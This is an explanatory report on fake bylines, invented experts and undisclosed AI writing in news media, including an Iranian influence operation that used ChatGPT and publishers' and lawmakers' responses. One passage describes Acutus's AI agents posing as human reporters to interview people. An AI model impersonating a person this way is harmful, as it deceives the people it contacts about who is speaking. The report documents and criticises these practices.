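A marketing company sends newspapers comments from an invented expert for free, because a client pays the company in the hope of getting its name into print. A freelancer who invents an interview usually wants money from the editor, while somebody writing propaganda may want only publication. Nobody has identified most of the people behind false bylines, so outsiders have to infer their motives from what they asked for and who benefited. Whether they sought payment is a good clue. Blanchard pressed Wired to pay her, whereas Robson gave the Ottawa Citizen three articles for free, and his work defended the Moroccan state.

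### Fees

The known rates are modest. Outrider pays $1,000 for an article, and Dwell pays from 50 cents a word, so a 1,000-word guide would earn at least $500. Naked Politics pays £75. The impostor at Science got £1,000. Blanchard asked Dispatch for $670 for a story that was supposed to require up to a week in Colorado. That fee would make little sense for a reporter who had to pay for flights and a motel, but someone who never made the trip could still profit from it.

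Nobody has published a fake freelancer's financial records, so the calculation below is only illustrative. It compares an honest freelancer who puts work into each pitch with someone who has a chatbot write the pitches and the article. Both get $300 for each article they sell.

| | Honest freelancer | Fake freelancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to write one pitch | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Pitches for each paid article | 10 | 100 |
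| Total time spent pitching | 30 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Time spent on the article | 25 hours | 3 hours |
| Earnings per hour | about $5.50 | about $26 |

The fake freelancer earns nearly five times as much per hour as the honest one, even though editors accept the fake pitches only a tenth as often. If editors caught half of the fake articles before paying for them, the fake freelancer's rate would drop to about $13 an hour, still more than double the honest rate. The advantage depends on each fake pitch taking only five minutes to write. If each took an hour, the fake freelancer would earn less than $3 an hour, below the honest rate.

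The sender also takes up editors' time. If each of the 99 editors who reject the pitch spends three minutes reading it, together they lose about five hours for every article sold.

Even so, the total income may be small. Hune-Brown first listed two dozen articles under Goldiee's name. If each had paid $500, which is a guess, she would have made $12,000 in three and a half years, or less than $300 a month. That is too little to live on in Toronto, but it would go much further in Nigeria, where the government set the minimum wage in 2024 at 70,000 naira a month, then worth less than $50.

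Several of the senders seem to live in countries with low wages, and a gap in living costs would explain why someone might go to this much trouble for $300. Hune-Brown thinks Goldiee comes from Nigeria, and the people behind two other pitches told editors that they were in Nigeria and Pakistan. But these are inferences from a writer's work, or statements by people whom an editor had just caught out, and they don't establish where any particular author lives. Living costs may not be the whole explanation either, because honest journalists in Lagos or Karachi have as much reason to pitch foreign magazines.

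### How a mention in a newspaper becomes valuable

Other false authors and experts make their money from a client, who typically wants to rank higher in Google's search results. A shop near the top gets visitors for months without paying for advertisements, and links from well-known news sites can help it get there.

The basic idea goes back to PageRank, the method that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published in 1998. PageRank treats a link from one web page to another as a recommendation, and it gives more weight to recommendations from pages that have many good recommendations themselves. Each page shares its score among the pages it links to. In the original formula, the score of a page A is

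PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C is the number of links on each of those pages, and d is a constant, usually 0.85.

If a newspaper page has a score of 100 and contains 20 links, it adds 0.85 × 100 / 20 = 4.25 to the score of each page it links to. A blog page with a score of 1 and 20 links adds only 0.0425, so the shop would need 100 such blog links to match one from the newspaper.

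Google now combines links with many other signals, and its rules forbid buying links to improve a site's ranking. Many news sites also mark their outgoing links as "nofollow", a request that search engines not count them, although since 2019 Google has treated the tag as a hint it can ignore. The value of one mention is therefore hard to estimate. Marketers evidently think mentions are worth something, because they send out an enormous number of quotations to get them.

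A shop that sells painting kits can invent a therapist to get its name into a newspaper. The newspaper has no reason to write about the shop itself, but it may well quote a therapist on how to relax, and by convention it will say where the therapist works, often with a link.

### Invented experts

Journalist-request platforms make it easy to get a false expert quoted. A reporter who needs a sleep specialist within hours posts a request on a service such as Qwoted. Public relations (PR) people send in comments from their clients, and the reporter picks one and pastes it into the article. This saves the reporter an afternoon of phone calls. It also makes chatbots useful for answering requests, because they can produce a tidy paragraph on sleep, mortgages or dog anxiety within a minute of the request being posted.

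Qwoted has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts, according to *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026). One was "James Allen", a finance expert from a company called Billpin, whom CBS News, the New York Post and Business Insider had featured. Qwoted flagged his account because it kept submitting AI-generated text and failed the platform's identity checks. Allen's LinkedIn profile has since disappeared, Billpin's website is blank, and he has not answered requests to show he exists.

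Dan Simon, Qwoted's chief executive, told Waugh that real agencies represent both fake experts and real people with fake expertise. The real people would pass any identity check. Another investigation, *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026), found a carpet company's e-commerce specialist advising on pest control and the head of a coupon website advising on personal finance. Both may well exist, but it is not clear why readers should take their advice.

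Communicate Magazine's *Fake experts expose trust risks for journalists and PRs* (2026) summarises a Press Gazette investigation that found more than 50 unverifiable experts whom British news outlets had cited over 1,000 times, an average of about 20 citations each. This suggests that an invented expert can be used repeatedly once one newspaper has accepted them. Several of the businesses involved had links to outside agencies that specialise in search rankings. Journalists said they received hundreds of dubious press releases a week from senders who changed their details to avoid being blocked.

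Waugh and Ponsford then looked at 250 articles that quoted "experts", 50 each from the British titles The Sun, the Daily Express, the Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star. They counted 24 experts who did not exist, whom they could not trace, or whom the article did not name. Nearly all the articles they highlighted had come from PR people who wanted links or mentions for a company.

This high rate of roughly one in ten can't be generalized to the British press, because Press Gazette chose titles that had published fake experts before and searched for phrases such as "expert warns", which mostly find light consumer stories. An expert who can't be traced may also still be real. Press Gazette removed one woman from its list of questionable experts after the dating site she spoke for defended her experience and said it had not supplied a suspicious photograph of her.

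"Jessie Chambers" was a prolific travel writer for Global Work and Travel, with an AI-generated portrait. The company admitted to Waugh and Ponsford that she was an "editorial byline and representative voice" for its staff's knowledge. This defence has some merit, because companies have always put out statements that no single person wrote, and the travel advice may have been sound. But the company could have signed the advice with its own name. A face and a career suggest to readers that a particular traveller has been to these places and is willing to answer for what she says.

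The harm is more serious when the invented person is a clinician. Waugh (2026) reports in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" appeared in the media more than 30 times within a few months. She was supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus and the expert in residence at Davincified, which sells paint-by-numbers kits. She advised Forbes readers on self-care and Parade readers on how to retire, and told a psychology website that she had helped somebody "finally feel their grief".

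Waugh could find no sign of her practice. Her Facebook and LinkedIn profiles led back to Davincified, her photograph appeared to be AI-generated, and nobody replied when he asked her to verify her identity. Qwoted removed her after finding that her details were false. Her advice on sunlight or the best colour for a nursery was unlikely to hurt anyone. But a grieving reader may take a therapist's account of a patient as evidence that a treatment works, even though the patient may not have existed.

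Fake experts spread partly because newspapers benefit from them too. Alex Cassidy, whose marketing company NeoMam helped with the 250-article study, told Waugh and Ponsford that journalists on unrealistic deadlines have every reason not to check, so "the fastest PR wins". Cassidy's company competes with the agencies he criticises, but his explanation fits how the platforms work. A free comment that arrives in ten minutes is cheaper than an interview, and a light article about sleep earns the newspaper about the same with either.

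### Four bylines that promoted cryptocurrencies

A client gets more from a sympathetic article than from one quotation. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Press Gazette investigation into four freelance financial writers: Nikolai Kuznetsov, Reuben Jackson, Luis Aureliano and Joe Liebkind. More than 1,000 articles have appeared under their names in outlets including Forbes, HuffPost and VentureBeat. Their portraits are stock photographs or probably AI-generated, and none has a clear online history apart from the articles.

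All four often recommended cryptocurrencies promoted by MarketAcross, a PR firm for crypto companies. One was Gladius, which later collapsed. A defunct website for Kuznetsov listed the same address as InboundJunction, a marketing company with the same founders as MarketAcross.

A managing partner of both companies denied that their employees operated the profiles and said any activity seemed to be years old. The shared address is the best evidence against that denial, but it doesn't prove who wrote the articles. The writers' shared liking for the same coins is weaker evidence, because four independent writers could have received the same press releases. There is stronger evidence that the four people are invented, since none of the outlets could show Press Gazette that they were real and none of the writers replied.

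If the firm or one of its clients was behind the bylines, the publications' fees hardly mattered, because a company selling a new coin to the public could gain far more from one persuasive article than any magazine would pay. It could offer articles for free, which would have made its writers attractive to an editor with a small budget. Some of this work dates from about 2017, so whoever did it did not use ChatGPT.

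### The Iranian "Bogus Bylines" operation

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on two covert influence operations that had used its models. OpenAI called the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines". Its operators placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven journalists who did not exist. OpenAI could read what the operators had typed into ChatGPT, so this case shows the work behind the emails. Editors who dealt with Robson or Blanchard never saw that work.

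The operators called their journalists Alice Johnson, Jenny Williams, Michael Harrison, Ericka Feusier, Sophia Gonzalez, Noah Lamington and Ervin B. Hoskins. Most were supposedly American, and Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) explains that several had social media profiles and that ChatGPT wrote Harrison's professional biography. According to *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Washington Post report, OpenAI's online checking tool identified a newspaper's photograph of Hoskins as made with the company's image software.

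The operators instructed ChatGPT in Persian. They gave it a draft in English and asked it to assess the draft against a particular publication's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions and, once the operators approved them, wrote a covering email to the editor. Many honest writers who are not native speakers of English use chatbots this way. An editor who objected only to AI prose could not have told the operators apart from these writers.

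The articles went through very different amounts of checking before publication. Some appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where members can post without an editor reading the text first. At least 21, under four of the names, appeared in Middle East Monitor, a London site with nearly two million Facebook followers, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). That is more than a fifth of the known total, so the network gained a lot by getting past one publication's opinion editors.

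The Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly, trusted PeaceVoice, an organisation that regularly supplied it with columns. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column by "Hoskins" thoughtful. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception either.

Most of the articles were not crude. i24NEWS describes one in which "Hoskins" discussed France's ban on the Israeli minister Itamar Ben Gvir, criticising him but supporting Israel's security. "Lamington" wrote about the dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox Israelis into the army. "Gonzalez" argued in a more pointed article that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had pushed Donald Trump into the war with Iran.

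Mina points out that none of these arguments had to be false, and that readers were mainly misled about who was making them. People reading an opinion column rely on who wrote it as well as on the argument, which they don't need to do with a mathematical proof. An American who warns that a war will hurt Americans seems to be speaking against his own government at some risk to himself, while readers would expect an operator in Iran to write the same column. Readers who saw several of the names would also have thought that several people had reached these views independently.

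#### Who paid, and what they got

OpenAI could not say who was behind the operation. Its report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), says the activity looked like the work of "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign". The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*, however, opens by stating that Iran was responsible. The operators wrote in Persian, their ChatGPT accounts originated in Iran, and location labels on Hoskins's social media accounts also pointed there. This evidence supports a link to the country but doesn't identify a client, in the government or elsewhere.

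The operators used ChatGPT to help prepare progress reports. If they were contractors, they had to persuade a client that the money was well spent. Besides the articles, the network posted batches of comments on social media, including more than two dozen series of hostile replies to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the operators reported how many views the original posts received, but not how many people saw their comments.

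OpenAI called this misleading. If 400,000 people watch a video and three of them like a comment underneath, the client is told that the campaign reached 400,000 people. The comments mostly got a handful of likes, many from the network's own accounts. The client was probably being deceived as well as the readers.

The articles spread further than the comments. OpenAI rates influence operations by how far their material spreads, using the six-category Breakout Scale, which its investigator Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company. OpenAI put the comments in Category 2, for material that barely spreads beyond the accounts posting it, and the articles in Category 4, for material that reaches established media. Category 5 is for material that celebrities pass on, and Category 6 is for material that prompts a political response or creates a risk of violence.

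These categories measure where the material spread, not whether it changed anyone's opinions. An operation roughly reaches Category 4 when real publications run its articles, even if hardly anyone reads them. Middle East Monitor has two million followers who could have seen a link, but there do not seem to be published figures for how many opened one or changed their minds about the war.

OpenAI has reason to take the placements seriously. Of the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. In a 2024 interview carried by KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, Nimmo said AI could write the material but operators still struggled to "land it in front of people in a way that seems credible". Pitching to editors is one solution, because a small publication already has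 readers who trust it.

The Iranian operators seem to have got their articles published at almost no cost, simply by emailing them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an earlier operation from China that put long articles critical of the United States into Latin American media, possibly by paying for the space. Both operations received a Category 4 rating.

#### How much of this needed AI

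The operation produced almost 100 articles in about 15 months, or six or seven a month, which a couple of good writers could have managed without AI. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI as saying that the operation resembled those from before AI but "used AI to make some of the workflows easier". AI probably helped most by making the English fluent. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish their work.

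The obvious precedent is "Alice Donovan", an invented freelancer in a Russian campaign that came to light in 2017. The American left-wing site CounterPunch was among the outlets that published her, and its editors wrote a long account of how it happened. Nearly ten years later, CounterPunch published "Sophia Gonzalez". An outlet that welcomes dissenting views from strangers will keep attracting people who pose as dissenters, even when its editors know this happens.

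Blocking the accounts did not stop the articles either. OpenAI had banned all the operation's accounts by August 2026, according to Iran Journal, but the Port St. Joe Star ran its Hoskins column in September and the latest article OpenAI found is from October. The operators may have had finished drafts waiting with editors or moved to another chatbot. The name "Michael Harrison" had already turned up in March, when Meta shut down an Iranian campaign on its platforms, and somebody might have noticed the name if publications had a shared list of exposed ones.

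### Publishers that invent their own writers

When a publisher invents the writers itself, no one has to fool an editor. In the best-known example, the technology site Futurism reported in November 2023 that Sports Illustrated's website had run product reviews by authors such as "Drew Ortiz", whose portrait was for sale on a site that sold AI-generated faces. The Arena Group, which then published the magazine, said a contractor, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the articles and had assured Arena that people wrote them under pen names. Arena ended the contract.

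Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that AdVon produced between 10,000 and 90,000 reviews with AI for more than 150 publishers. In a training video, a manager told staff to "keep regenerating" a review until it was usable. Employees told Futurism that they had never tried the products. One review of weightlifting belts digressed into a paragraph about Gucci.

In Belgium, reporters at the public broadcaster VRT found that Ventures Media, which publishes the Belgian edition of the fashion magazine Elle, was using invented personas for articles that AI had written partly or entirely. Two of the reporters explained their investigation in Eurovision News Spotlight's *Spotlight Review #10* (2025). Fashion news is easy to produce this way because much of it repackages press releases and social media posts, and readers rarely have reason to contact the author.

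Other companies have bought publications for their existing reputations. Clickout Media, which makes money by sending readers to gambling sites, acquired video game sites and used invented writers on them. A site with 20 years of incoming links has a search ranking that a new casino guide would take a long time to earn, and the new owner can use that ranking immediately.

Brown Brothers Media seems to have run false bylines on the largest scale. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company buys publications with an established speciality, such as space travel or parenting, and fills them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Former insiders said it dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024. According to Press Gazette's running list, the company gave the articles fake bylines and journalist profiles.

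The company claimed in 2025 to have more than 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders cannot easily check. A rough calculation with invented prices shows why it would want to do without writers. If advertisers pay $5 per thousand views, 50 million views bring in $250,000 a month. Paying people $50 an article for 5,000 articles would use up all of it, while a chatbot that wrote them for ten cents each would cost $500. Articles this cheap can make a profit even if very few people read each one.

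This explains why publishers use AI but not why they invent people, since they could sign the articles with the name of the site. One likely reason is that Google advises website owners to consider whether readers can tell who wrote a page, and encourages bylines that lead to information about the author. A publisher without authors can appear to follow that advice by making some up. Readers also tend to trust a recommendation for a pram more if it seems to come from a mother of three.

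Acutus, the news site whose AI agents posed as reporters, also deceived the people it interviewed. An email from a supposed Acutus reporter, "Michael Chen", invited Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode to answer written questions about an AI bill in Tennessee. Futurism reports that web searches found no such journalist and that the site's code referred to an "AI interviewer". According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, Acutus had published nearly 100 articles. Only circumstantial evidence supports the headline's claim that the site is linked to a political fund associated with OpenAI, and Acutus's motive remains unclear.

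### Being deceived and doing the deceiving

Readers who believe in Drew Ortiz or Margaux Blanchard are in much the same position, but the publishers' positions are very different. Wired lost money and some of its reputation when it published Blanchard, so it had a strong reason to find out what had happened and take the article down. A company that invents its own writers earns money for as long as the articles stay up. It already knows the writers are fake, so the exposure has to come from former employees or other journalists. When Harrison Dupré and Christian began asking questions, Brown Brothers Media started deleting large amounts of its content.

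Pen names make it a little harder to say which bylines are fraudulent. Newspapers have run columns under shared or invented names for centuries, and few people would call it fraud if several staff members took turns writing as the same gardening columnist. Those columns were still written by people who knew something about gardening. An AI-generated review under an invented name has no real author, and in AdVon's case nobody involved had handled the product.

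If Arena's account is true, Sports Illustrated falls somewhere in between. Its managers bought reviews in bulk from a contractor and put the magazine's name on them, apparently without asking to meet any of the reviewers, but they did not invent Ortiz. Newspapers that print free comments from untraceable experts make a similar trade-off. They would rather not publish a fake, but checking would cost them more than the article is worth.

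## Real authors who use AI without saying so

An article can mislead readers about who wrote its sentences even if the author is real, the quotations are accurate and the argument is the author's own. In 2026 four publications learned that contributors had used AI on opinion articles without telling readers. The Sydney Morning Herald and the Australian site Crikey removed the articles, the Financial Times added a note, and The Wall Street Journal defended its author.

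### What the four authors did

Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister, seems to have used AI the least. She wrote a series for Crikey in February and March. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of the latest article. Tarnawsky told the editors that she had used ChatGPT to proofread the article, check that it made sense, and suggest subheadings and sometimes better phrasing. Tobitt reports that Crikey removed that article and three earlier ones because its guidelines prohibit AI.

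Crikey's editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that the site should have sent Tarnawsky its guidelines before she submitted the article. Crikey publishes the guidelines for anyone who writes for the site, so Tarnawsky could have looked them up. But a new contributor could easily assume that a ban on AI doesn't cover proofreading. The Saturday Paper was more lenient, although its publisher also bans AI in producing its journalism. It kept an article by Tarnawsky online with a note about her limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus.

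Cath Ellis, who is responsible for quality and integrity at Western Sydney University, relied on AI much more. Her column for the Herald answered another academic's complaint that students were using chatbots to write their essays. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes her advice to students: "Don't outsource your thinking".

The university said Ellis had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material to Microsoft's Copilot, which summarised it and gave her prompts. It said the early drafts came from this process. Ellis said she had written the column "with" AI, which was very different from AI writing it. The university then used AI to edit and proofread the column, according to Plagiarism Today's *When AI Policies Collide* (2026).

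Ellis had followed her employer's approach to AI, and the university called all this "sophisticated and appropriate". But she had broken the Herald's rules. Its executive editor, Luke McIlveen, said that AI "cannot be used to write stories for publication", and the paper removed the column, as did The Age in Melbourne. Nobody had told the Herald about Copilot, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1512*.

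In an August column for the Financial Times, Ricardo Hausmann argued that Donald Trump's tariffs had not reduced America's current account deficit. Readers soon complained in the comments that it sounded like AI. According to Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article*, the paper added a note at the top three days after publication. The note said that Hausmann had used AI to condense a longer draft before the paper edited it, and that the paper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. The code actually bars AI from writing article text by default, but allows exceptions that meet certain conditions and are approved by someone at the paper.

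Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter about journalism, doubts that the rule is sensible. In *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, Tofel (2026) asks why a writer shouldn't use AI to condense his own work when Microsoft Word has long flagged problems in people's sentences. One answer is that a model asked to shorten a draft usually rewrites it and selects which qualifications to drop. But Hausmann could compare the shortened version with the longer draft. Ellis would have found it much harder to compare a column with 40,000 words of notes.

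Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal published an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticizing Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening in the bond market. The op-ed drew attention partly because the two men had once worked together. In NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller said "of course I used AI" and compared it to using a calculator. One AI detector indicated that AI had written the whole column, but Druckenmiller denied this and said he had rejected many of the AI's suggestions.

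The Journal said the billionaire had broken none of its policies. It did not tell readers about the AI when it published the column or add a note after he confirmed using it, according to Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*.

Nearly everything known about how these four people used AI comes from them or their employers, who had reason to play it down. None of them seems to have published a chat log or an earlier draft. Walsh and Tarnawsky gave quite different accounts of the same article, and nobody outside Crikey can tell which is closer to the truth.

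### The case for human writing

People who object to AI drafting often make two separate complaints, one about honesty and one about using AI at all. After the Ellis affair, the engineer Alan Finkel argued that every reader deserves to know whether a text is human or AI. He also argues, in *Writing is an exercise in the art of persuasion*, that writers who use AI lose the art of persuading. Chris Jones, the Chicago Tribune's opinion editor, wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans". Labelling an article as AI-drafted would address Finkel's first complaint, but Jones would still reject it.

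Readers normally take a byline to mean that the named person wrote the article, so they are misled if a chatbot wrote it. The Stanford Daily's *Letter from the Editors* compares this to a student handing in a paper that AI wrote. The comparison supports being open about AI, but it is a poor argument for banning it. Teachers set essays so that students will practise thinking and writing, but that isn't why people read Druckenmiller on bonds.

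A better argument for a ban is that people work out what they think by writing. Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, told NOTUS that using AI raises questions about how much time and thought went into a piece. An author may discover while writing a paragraph that the argument doesn't work, but it is much easier to miss the problem when reading a fluent draft. A columnist could approve a chatbot's draft as readily as Sally Augustin accepted her quotation in Dwell.

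This worry applies most to Ellis. Her 40,000 words of notes could have become many different columns, and Copilot's summary must have influenced which one she wrote. The worry applies less to Hausmann, who had done the thinking and written a full draft before AI changed how he expressed his ideas.

### Gigot's defence

*Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes at length from a column in which Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion pages, answered his critics. Gigot thinks editors should ask whether an article contains the author's original argument, and whether the author has the "standing and credibility" to make it. He said nobody could doubt that Druckenmiller's column gave his genuine opinion. Politicians and chief executives already employ speechwriters, Gigot wrote, and he asked how different that was from using AI to streamline an essay. He suspected that Druckenmiller's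 staff had helped with his earlier articles.

Helen Jung of The Oregonian wouldn't let AI generate an argument or a draft, but she said it would be hard to justify forbidding ordinary contributors to polish their writing with AI while newspapers run columns that communications staff write for executives. A ban on AI polishing can therefore favour people rich enough to employ a writer. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) also points out that junior staff and PR firms have long written articles for famous people.

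Critics can consistently object to both ghostwriting and undisclosed AI use. The media critic Dan Kennedy, in *AI commentaries are an abomination* (2026), describes the byline on a ghostwritten article as deceptive too. The two practices also differ somewhat. A speechwriter normally interviews the client, can ask what the client means and can be fired for making something up. Speechwriters are also expensive, which limits how many ghostwritten columns an editor receives.

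Gigot doesn't let his own staff use AI to draft columns or editorials, because readers need to know that the Journal isn't subcontracting its "ideas or prose" to a machine. So he accepts that prose matters to readers, at least when the author writes for a living. He makes an exception for outside experts, whom people read for what they know. The exception is reasonable for an investor with decades of experience, but it would be a poor excuse for a freelancer like Goldiee, whom editors pay to report and write.

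Gigot's test also depends on knowing the author. The Journal had dealt with Druckenmiller for many years, so its editors could judge whether the views were his. Editors who published "Daniel Robson" did not know the author, and his articles also appeared to contain sincere, original arguments. An editor who applied the test fairly would have to be much stricter with strangers than with people they knew. Fortune (2026) reports that some of Druckenmiller's critics may have expected a retraction or an apology, but that he and the paper both responded with a defence.

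Gigot is less convincing on disclosure. According to a summary of his column by the Greek newspaper To Vima, he doubts that editors could require it without interrogating every contributor about chatbot use. A publication can put one question about AI on a form, as The Food Section does, although some people will lie. Druckenmiller readily told a reporter that he had used AI, so he would probably have told an editor who asked. Once he had said so publicly, the Journal could have added a sentence to the column disclosing it.

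Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Nover that the Journal should at least have done that. LoGiurato (2026) reports in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some of the Journal's reporters and their union were also worried about the precedent. The reporters work under separate standards from the opinion pages, but many readers probably don't know that.

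### Alex Preston's review

In January 2026 The New York Times published Alex Preston's review of *Watching Over Her*, a novel by Jean-Baptiste Andrea. A reader noticed that some of the review's details and language resembled Christobel Kent's earlier review in The Guardian. Preston, a freelancer, said he had used an AI tool on a draft he had written and failed to spot that the tool had added material from Kent's review. Tobitt reports that the Times stopped working with him, though it found no problems in his earlier reviews.

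The case doesn't show what would be wrong with AI text that copied nobody, because Preston also broke the Times's existing rule against using another writer's work without credit. It still seems to support a ban on AI writing, since a reviewer who obeyed one would not have copied Kent in this way. In April the union representing the paper's journalists cited the review in a letter to management, quoted by Bolies (2026), as evidence that AI-generated work makes the paper lose its readers' trust.

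Preston's case is more awkward for Gigot. Preston had read the book and written a draft, so the overall verdict may well have been his own, and he was willing to put his name to the review. If that were enough, the review would have been acceptable. Gigot could fairly reply that copied material isn't original, but then authors have to know where each sentence came from as well as agree with it, and someone who lets a chatbot rewrite a draft often doesn't know.

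Kennedy recalls a similar distinction from Joe Biden's 1988 presidential campaign. Nobody minded that Biden used his speechwriters' words, but using those of the British politician Neil Kinnock drove him out of the race. A politician can ask a speechwriter whether a line is new, but a chatbot may answer that question confidently and wrongly. Preston would therefore have needed to compare the finished text with his draft and search for anything he didn't recognise.

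The argument is also hard to separate from the wording in a review. A column on tariffs can make the same case in different words, but a critic's description of a character is often the judgement itself. *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review*, written by a literary critic for The Conversation, objects that Preston's apology implies that removing the overlap would have solved the problem, when the deeper question is whether critics should use AI at all. That objection seems right for reviews and personal essays, because readers come to them for one person's response to a book or an event.

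### What publishers' rules allow

After the Druckenmiller column, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab contacted opinion editors at 24 American newspapers. None of those who replied would accept AI-written articles, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*. That article is itself an example of open AI drafting, with a notice that AI drafts such posts and editors then revise them. The papers' rules for outside contributors differ a good deal:

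| Publisher | What contributors may use AI for | What they may not do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The New York Times | High-level brainstorming, without entering material meant for the article | Draft, edit, clean up or rephrase any of their writing |
| USA Today | Basic spelling and grammar checks | Use any other AI assistance |
| Los Angeles Times | Research and reporting | Submit generated text |
| Financial Times | Exceptional uses that the paper has approved | Generate article text, or condense a draft |
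| The Wall Street Journal | Research, grammar, editing and, in Druckenmiller's case, drafting | Submit an argument that isn't their own |

The Journal's row in the table is based on Gigot's statements, because Tobitt found no published AI guidelines for its contributors. It is therefore hard to say that Druckenmiller broke a rule. Tarnawsky was subject to a written rule, but nobody had sent it to her. Editors could avoid both problems by stating their AI rule in the commissioning email.

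The New York Times did something like this in May, when it emailed its policy to all its freelancers. The policy, which Pugliese reproduces in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, forbids them to submit anything they have put into a generative AI tool. A writer who asks a chatbot whether a finished draft is clear, then submits it unchanged, has broken the rule. The paper can't see this happen, and the writer may not think of it as using AI to write.

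The Times told Harrison Dupré, in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*, that its staff have separate guidelines and approved tools. According to eWeek, the 2025 staff rules barred them from using AI to draft or significantly revise an article, which leaves room for smaller edits. So the Times is stricter with freelancers than with staff, while the Journal's opinion pages are stricter with staff. The Times can at least choose its employees' software and train them to use it. Gigot, by contrast, is thinking of contributors who have something to say but no great talent for writing.

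A strict rule against AI doesn't help anyone decide whether a writer broke it. On 25 November the Times published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, and readers soon accused him of using AI because a detector had flagged most of the essay. Alpert told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, that he wrote it himself, knew the paper's policy, and had occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. He asked whether writers must now document how they work in case they have to defend themselves.

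Some publishers allow far more use of AI. At Cleveland.com, an "AI rewrite specialist" uses a chatbot to turn reporters' material into articles and then checks the facts, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). The editor, Chris Quinn, hoped this would give reporters more time to gather information. In September, while the reporter Kaitlin Durbin was on her honeymoon, the site published a story under her name that she had neither written nor reviewed. It later changed the byline to a desk whose page discloses its use of AI. Disclosure should protect reporters too, since readers will blame Durbin for any mistake under her name.

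### What the law requires

The European Union has a disclosure rule for AI text, with a large exception for journalism. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform people about matters of public interest. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, although a July amendment postponed other parts of the Act. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

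The exception applies if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Hausmann's and Druckenmiller's columns appeared after the duty began, and both newspapers have readers in the EU. Even if Article 50 covered the columns, the papers could probably rely on the exception, because their editors handled the columns and the papers are responsible for what they publish.

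On a plain reading, the editor doesn't have to know that AI wrote the text. An editor who reviewed a Blanchard article in good faith could meet the first condition, even though the review missed that the people in it were invented. The rule is more likely to affect sites that publish AI articles automatically. In 2025 the publisher of Elle in Belgium told reporters that it was testing AI-generated articles that no editor had reviewed. If it did that today with articles about politics or health, it would have to tell readers. It might not have to for articles about handbags, which might not count as a matter of public interest.

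In New York, State Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblymember Nily Rozic have proposed the FAIR News Act. It would require news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially created, and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. In the EU, by contrast, review can remove the need for a label. The New York bill might have required a label on Druckenmiller's column, depending on how much of it AI wrote. It would be less likely to cover Tarnawsky's subheadings and proofreading.

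American publishers would probably challenge such a law under the First Amendment. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from politicians they had criticised, because it interfered with editors' decisions about what to publish. The bill's supporters could argue that a short factual label is a smaller burden than a whole article, but courts give newspapers a lot of protection.

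For now, a contributor's duty to tell an editor about AI comes mainly from the contract. The Times's memo reminds freelancers that their contracts require them to follow its ethics policy, so the paper has clear grounds to stop working with those who don't. A publisher that never sent its rules has a much weaker claim. American publishers also have a copyright reason to ask. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that prompts alone don't make a person the author of a model's output, though people keep the rights to what they write themselves. A newspaper that buys a mostly AI-written column may therefore be unable to stop another site from copying much of it.

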